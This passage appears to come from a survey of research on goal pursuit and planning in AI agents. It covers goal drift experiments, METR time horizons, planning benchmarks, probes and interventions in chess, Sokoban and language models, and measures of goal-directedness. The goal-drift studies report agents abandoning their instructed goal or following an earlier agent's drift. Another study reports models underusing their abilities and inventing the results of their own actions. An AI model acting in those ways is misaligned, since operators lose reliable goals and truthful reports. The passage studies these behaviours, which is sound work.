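To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. In another test, they kept the messages sent to the agent but replaced its own past replies with random text. The more replies they replaced, the more the agent drifted. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their earlier behaviour. However, many of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

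*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It used a stronger version of the explicit prompt and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure, except in GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave each one the record of a 30-step run by GPT-4o mini and had it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally followed the drift. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the record came from a run with a 32-step instrumental phase, only GPT-5.1 returned to it. Most of the others identified the current goal and invested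 new money accordingly, but they kept the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

How reliably a model puts system instructions above a user's messages was a poor guide to whether it would resist drift. The researchers tested this by giving models a user request that contradicted the system instructions. Only the two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt better than Qwen3-235B, but Qwen3-235B was quick to adopt another agent's drift.

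Menon and colleagues also tested a simulated emergency room, and found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. The agent was instructed to prioritize insured patients, while patient deaths and messages from the administration pushed it to treat the most severe cases first. A low drift score in this test therefore meant that the agent kept to its instruction, whether or not doing so was good behavior.

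These results and those on self-conditioning come from different tasks but point to a similar weakness. The record that keeps the goal available to the model also contains examples of what the agent has been doing. If those examples conflict with the goal, some models follow the examples. This is a particular risk when one agent continues another's work, a setup many harnesses now use.

### How far agents get

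METR measures agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans.

To measure it, METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve has the form

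chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes a one-hour task 67 per cent of the time and a four-hour task 33 per cent of the time.

In its paper, METR reported a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a statistical error since 2025, so small differences between older and newer figures may not mean much.

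The tasks behind a 16-hour time horizon are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The human times come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to new employees or freelancers. Somebody familiar with the work would be faster. A 16-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace a person for two working days. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and also when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

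The measure also depends on what counts as a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems and the agent has to remember what it has already tried. A 50 per cent success rate is too low for a lot of work, but measuring a 99 per cent time horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

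### Making plans and keeping track

Other tests help show which parts of a long task are still difficult. Until recently, researchers often argued that language models couldn't plan at all. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with specialised planning programs on 360 new problems, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and pushing boxes through a maze. Each problem described the actions by their preconditions and effects, as in the STRIPS format from the previous section. The models had to write a complete plan without tools, and a separate program checked it. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem.

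The researchers also replaced all the meaningful names with random strings. This makes no difference to a planning program, but it stops a language model from relying on what words like "truck" or "drive" normally mean.

| Planner or model | Problems solved, normal names | Problems solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
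| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan. Familiarity may have helped, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning often identified well-known puzzles such as Sokoban despite the random names. But it never identified four of the eight types of problem, and on those four types the model solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with normal ones.

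Results differed widely between problem types, which the overall totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems of one type, compared with 38 for the best planning program, but only 16 of 45 of another type, where LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that planning programs still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. The language models also used far more computing power and energy than the planning programs, which typically solved their problems within seconds on a single processor core.

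These problems provide all the relevant facts at the start, and nothing unexpected happens afterwards. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on data analysis in which the instructions change along the way. It has 68 projects, averaging about 33 requests each. The agents' files and calculations remain available throughout, and later requests build on earlier ones. In a project about film markets, for example, request 18 temporarily changes a cut-off for film length, and request 24 is for an analysis based on the scores from request 12 as they were before a later adjustment.

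Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best, but answered only 48.45 per cent of requests correctly on average. GPT-5.4 scored 43.50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.56 per cent. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a project. Agents were better at setting up an analysis than at changing it, and worst at returning to an earlier version. Xu and colleagues attributed 52 to 69 per cent of failures to the length of the task, including early errors that carried over into later answers. Harder requests late in a project may also explain some of the decline, since accuracy dropped when a request depended on more of the earlier ones.

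Taking more steps didn't reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170 steps per project and GPT-5.4 averaged 69, but their scores were similar. Codex, a more elaborate agent, scored 4.38 percentage points higher than the Gemini agent on a sample of the projects. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was accurately tracking the current state of the analysis.

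## Planning that arises inside trained networks

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search may have learned a vast collection of rules of thumb, or it may work through some future moves internally. Either would produce much the same moves, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which it does.

### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. Suppose a network steers the courier robot using only a camera picture. Researchers could record its activations at the start of many trips, note whether the robot later went to the key on each trip, and train a probe to predict this from the activations. If the probe also does well on new trips, the activations contain information about where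 the robot will go.

The network may not be using the information a probe finds, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the model's later outputs, although the task requires no planning. A probe can also learn much of the prediction task itself, so researchers often train a second probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

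In an *intervention*, researchers change a network's activations and observe the effect on its output. They can set some activations to zero (*ablation*), add chosen values to them (*steering*), or replace them with activations from a different input (*activation patching*). If they change the courier's activations so that the probe's reading switches from "key" to "door", and the robot then heads for the door, the information was guiding its behaviour. A large enough change can simply break the network, so researchers check whether similar changes elsewhere do less damage.

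### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally uses Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the search. This network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. It has 109 million parameters and a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores at each one.

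The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller, weaker version could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The network sees only the starting position. If it looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

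To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered version of each position, choosing a change that strongly affected the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched in activations from the altered position, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that one, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 per cent.

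The researchers also traced how this information travels between squares through parts of the network called *attention heads*. One head often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, where the network needs it for its decision. Setting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero cut the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, which should hide what the rook would attack from there. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this had an equally large effect 60 per cent of the time, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little.

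Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given where the first one did. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

These results come from positions that Jenner and colleagues selected because they seemed to require look-ahead. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere. The researchers also followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. They could not fully explain why patching the square of the opponent's reply mattered so little. The reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

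Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the player's next two moves, the fifth and seventh in the sequence. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe for the seventh move did poorly, though better than a probe on a random network. Cruz suggests the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

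The mechanism also depended on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. In two groups of puzzles where the opponent moved elsewhere, no single head had a strong effect. This looks more like several specialised mechanisms than one general procedure for looking ahead. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, and reports that disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. That is closer to search, although it doesn't show how the network would compare the two lines.

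### Plans in a box-pushing network

Leela's network learned from the results of an earlier version's searches, so it may have picked up look-ahead by imitating them. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without a search procedure or a separate world model. The game tests foresight because one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Their network was *recurrent*, meaning it carried activations forward from one step to the next. They concluded that it planned, partly because it solved more levels when they gave it *thinking steps*, in which it received the same picture again and its actions had no effect.

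Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and examined its activations. Six thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, with larger gains on levels that had long solutions. Some levels it solved only with this extra thinking time. Without it, the network pushed the first box on those levels onto a target about four steps too early. This was the same kind of mistake as the greedy courier's, since placing one box earns a reward of 1 and finishing the level earns 10.

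The researchers trained several probes to look for plans, then changed the activations to alter each probe's reading. The table gives each probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms, with 100 being perfect. It also shows how often the network's behaviour changed to match the altered reading.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction | Interventions that changed behaviour |
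|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the robot will move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the robot will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the robot's own route was fairly accurate, but changing what it read rarely changed the route. The network seems to rely mainly on its plan for the boxes. The box probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Interventions on the box plan often failed when the new direction would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose from 49.3 to 82.5 per cent. If they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

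Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), independently found similar plans in a network of this kind. They intervened on 200 simple handmade levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues used about 24,000 situations from difficult levels.

The plan that the probe reads becomes longer and more accurate during thinking steps. This helps explain why, early in a level, the robot sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster during them. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the robot then followed the route it had originally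 taken after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Training appears to have taught the network to accept a lower reward in exchange for more thinking time, mostly at the start of a level, when it is especially important to avoid a push that can't be undone.

A network can have a plan without having found it by search, which would involve comparing several plans. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the network revise its plan, but they found no sign that it held several at once or gave each a value. The thinking time it needed for a level also didn't match the number of positions an A\* search had to explore. They therefore think, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan using rules of thumb.

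### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model, which writes one token at a time, could complete a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could improvise and look for a rhyme at the end of the line, or it could choose the last word in advance and write towards it (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025). In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of the second approach in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

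At the line break, before the model had written any of the next line, its activations already included a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that component, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a component for "green", the model ended the line with "green", although it didn't rhyme. The carrot example shows both *forward planning*, in which an early representation causes a later word, and *backward planning*, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to that later word. Here, the model had to set up a comparison to end the line with "rabbit", but not to end it with "habit".

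This evidence consisted of a few examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added this difference at a single point near the end of the first line. In one model, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the earlier words in the second line had prepared for the rhyme, they removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete the second line. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, although planning was weaker in the smaller ones.

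Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in the Qwen-3 models they tested, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only if the model will follow it with "accountant". The largest model reliably produced "an" in cases like this, while the two smallest always produced "a". Switching off the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, so those features were affecting which article the models produced.

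Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40 per cent of the time, but the words they wrote before the rhyme didn't make it easier to reach. Near the end of the second line, the models retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line, which is closer to improvising. The researchers did find a few features that prepared for a short phrase, such as "in the night".

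The two papers define planning in much the same way, so the disagreement probably comes from their tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for the last word, so only the second line could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Both found more planning in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also reports that probes predict the rhyme better at the line break than at the next position, and that this difference grows with model size, although a probe alone can't show that a model uses the information.

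Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on language models to plan. The model learns to predict an existing text, so if it fails to prepare for a later word, the text still supplies the correct words leading up to it. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, since the model has to continue from its own output. A rhyme is only a few words away, so none of these experiments shows a language model silently planning a task that takes many hours.

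### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot be good at many long tasks without learning how its environment works. They did this without looking inside a network. The result is relevant to Rodney Brooks's proposal that intelligent behaviour is possible without internal models.

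The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay the same over time. The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It can receive many goals. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the lift, then the post room", or a choice between sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

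The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues showed how to recover the environment's probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses. Suppose that, unknown to the experimenter, the courier robot's attempts to step right from a certain cell succeed 80 per cent of the time. The experimenter offers the robot two alternative goals for ten attempts: at most k successes, or more than k. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. The chance of more than 7 successes is about 68 per cent, so at k = 7 a competent robot chooses more than k. At k = 8 it switches, because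 the chance of at most 8 successes is about 62 per cent. The switch at 8 out of 10 points to a success rate of about 80 per cent. By repeating this for every state and action, the experimenter can build a complete world model.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is the estimate, the error has the limit

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a true probability of 0.8, this gives:

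| Goal depth | Largest error, failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals with 1,001 subgoals reveals as much as a perfect agent on goals with 101. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the estimate from a perfect agent on goals with 101 subgoals is only guaranteed to be within about 0.0045 of the true probability, a margin more than four times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long tasks without having learned about unlikely outcomes.

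The result is different for a myopic agent, which optimizes only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent perfectly achieves every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices can't be used to infer useful bounds on the environment's probabilities. This is because the same policy can be the best one whatever a given probability is. A myopic agent might still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to achieve these goals.

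They also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The average error was still low, and it fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, at least in a simple environment.

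Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions, so the agent may choose at random and need not see the full state. The error limit is looser as a result, and the agent's failure rate must be below one half. This requirement is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the experimenter's two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

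Cifuentes explains why even an agent that can't tell where it is must know how its world works. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. For the goals in the proof, it can also move at random after its first choice, because they don't penalise taking a long time. If they did, the result might no longer hold. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying probabilities.

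Neither version of the theorem shows that an agent uses its world model to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out for theirs. A courier robot that looked up the right action for every goal and situation in an enormous table would pass the test without predicting anything as it moved. The table would contain the information needed for a world model, but the experimenter would be the one who built the model from it. The theorem also doesn't cover the chess and Sokoban networks, because each has only one goal. The evidence that those networks use internal plans comes from the interventions.

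An agent could also have a good world model but plan badly with it. Its choices might then fail to meet the theorem's conditions and reveal little about that model, though a probe might still find it in the agent's activations.

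## Testing whether a system is pursuing a goal

A test of goal pursuit can't rely on success alone, because success also depends on ability and luck. A courier robot that always steps right will reach the job worth 10 in the original corridor, but it would take the same steps if the job weren't there. Another courier may keep trying to fetch the key and never get it because its wheels slip. Judging the robots only by completed jobs would lead to the wrong conclusion that the first was pursuing a goal and the second wasn't.

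### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an observer is justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. He called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. For example, an observer could predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its code, but either would take enormous effort. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move.

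Like the 1943 classification by Rosenblueth and colleagues, this test relies on what an observer can see, but it also requires that attributing a goal to the system improve predictions of its behavior. A compass needle fails the test because magnetism predicts its movement just as easily as saying that it wants to point north. But saying that a courier wants to reach its parcel can replace a long list of rules about walls, detours and locked doors. It remains unclear how much a goal has to improve the predictions, and what they should be compared with.

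### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have a more direct test, *outcome devaluation*, in which they make an animal's reward worthless and check whether the behaviour stops. This separates goal-directed behaviour, in which the animal selects actions for their outcomes, from habit, which is automatic. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) notes that habit is also relatively insensitive to the value of the outcome.

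In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the rat want the food less, for example by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever and counts how often it presses. No food comes out during this test, because otherwise the rat could learn from the new experience that pressing brings food it no longer wants. A rat that presses much less from the start was pressing for the food, while one that carries on has formed a habit. Rats often pass this test after a little training and fail it after a lot, so an action can start as goal pursuit and become a habit.

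The same test would distinguish two of the couriers from the section on value estimates. If both receive a message that somebody has cancelled the job worth 10, the courier that searches ahead goes left, while the one with stored action values still walks right, as it did when the jobs swapped places. Its training selected that walk for the reward, but the robot itself no longer makes the selection. The test works only if the system can understand the message, since a courier that can't read it would walk right whatever goal it was pursuing.

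### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices*, by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), turned the intentional stance into a calculation. It compares two hypotheses about a system: that it is an *agent* pursuing a goal, or that it is a *device* that merely turns inputs into outputs. The observer gives each hypothesis a starting probability, higher for simpler goals, then updates it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the system's behaviour. The hypothetical agent usually takes the best action for its goal but sometimes acts at random, which allows for imperfect behaviour.

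Suppose an observer watches a courier robot choose left or right once in each of five corridors. The parcel is on the right in three corridors and on the left in two, and the robot goes towards it every time. The observer compares a device hypothesis, that the robot always steps right, with an agent hypothesis, that it wants the parcel, and allows each a 5 per cent chance of error on each choice. Both hypotheses predict the three right-hand choices equally well. For each left-hand choice, the agent hypothesis gave a probability of 95 per cent and the device hypothesis 5 per cent, a ratio of 19 to 1. Together, the two left-hand choices favour the agent hypothesis by 19², or 361 to 1. An observer who initially thought the device hypothesis was 100 times more likely would now favour the agent hypothesis by about 3.6 to 1.

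However, a device with the rule "step towards the side with the parcel" would predict the choices just as well as the agent does, so the comparison would depend on which description is simpler. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that comparing simplicity doesn't help in very small settings. A single choice between two options already has such a short description that adding a goal can't shorten it. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe for an agent trying to stop the water.

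### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock in a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

In their main example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. When it chooses a direction, it goes that way with a probability of 0.75 and slips the opposite way with a probability of 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

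0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing left becomes the better option, again with a 0.70 chance. If the mouse switches to left after enough trials to learn about the change, its choice depended on where it would end up. The experimenter can also move the cheese, to find out whether the choice depended on that. By changing each part of the set-up and recording which choices respond, researchers can work out which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes they serve. Outcome devaluation changes only what an outcome is worth, whereas this test can also change how the system could bring it about.

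A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced its heater with a cooling unit, it would still turn the unit on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that reinforcement learning would produce a different policy in a different environment, but that the finished policy generally no longer adapts. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

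A system that has finished training can still pass if it receives information about the change and can use it. The courier that searches ahead would pass, and a language model might adapt to a change described in its prompt.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how goal-directed a system is, based on Dennett's idea that a goal should help to predict behaviour. They describe the goal as a *utility function*, U, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. For a single decision, they then model a system that pursues this goal with some level of competence:

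π_β(a | s) = e^(βU(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βU(s, b))

Here π_β(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, U(s, a) is the expected utility of that action, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β sets the competence. At 0 the model acts at random, and as β rises it takes the best action more and more reliably. For each level of success, this is the most random policy that achieves it, so the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is

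MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/k)]

where k is the number of available actions and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. It measures how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than random guessing does, using whichever β predicts best.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, at which the model also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

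| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. The scores add up over several decisions, so a longer task can provide more evidence.

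Success at an easy task provides little evidence that a system is pursuing a particular goal. One experiment used policies that were always optimal in a simulated grid, but enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for pursuing the target fell because more policies would now have done well. The score stayed higher when the method searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its route better than the goal its designers had set.

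MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of goal pursuit without waiting a week. But the same result makes it hard to tell whether tomorrow's state is the system's final goal or only a step towards something later.

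The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. If they include the system's own actions as an outcome, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, since it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. If the researchers leave out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, which the system may still have.

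### Measuring effort separately from ability

Everitt and colleagues wanted to know whether language models use the abilities they have. They defined goal-directedness as

(R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R\* is the best result that a system with the model's abilities could achieve. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it often fails, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

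To estimate R\*, the researchers used tasks that they could divide into parts. In one task, a model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model could measure any block as often as it liked, but with a typical error of 10 per cent. The researchers separately asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers 17 and the model's 16.5, the model would score (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

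In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In some of these, it also had to build the towers while the program sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

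Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the margins were too small to be certain. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then measured each one once and built a suboptimal tower.

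The goal-directedness scores also differed from plain success rates. No model was perfect at planning and building two towers, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at following instructions to build a tower, but no better than the others at the whole task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still did worse than its abilities allowed.

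A model that gets a low score may still be trying, because it might be able to do each part of a task but be bad at combining them. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The greater length of the full tasks didn't fully explain the results either. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts one by one in a single long conversation than they did on the full task.

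Models may also have competing goals from their training, such as keeping answers short, that discourage them from measuring a block ten times. A model that does measure a block many times may just be stuck repeating its last action, as some of the weaker models were. The researchers couldn't systematically test the reasoning models available at the time because those models often invented the results of their own actions, so newer models may behave quite differently.

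### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes of a model's activations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to find its way through grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, one move at a time. It could see the whole grid as text. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

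In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent. Of its moves that weren't on a shortest route, 75 per cent were towards the key. In another version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with about half expected if it had no preference.

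This resembles outcome devaluation, because the key had lost its value but still influenced some of the model's choices. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its prompt. If so, the 100 per cent success rate with the locked door may overstate how well the model worked out that it needed the key, since a habit of collecting keys would have helped there too.

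The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified up to about 76 per cent of squares correctly. It was imprecise, but on average it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even in the largest grids. Arghal and colleagues used the reconstructed grid to check whether wrong moves made sense given what the model seemed to believe. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. In these cases, the model may have been trying to reach the goal with a wrong picture of where things were.

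That figure needs some caution because, in an open grid, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would match the reconstructed map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one at every grid size, so the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

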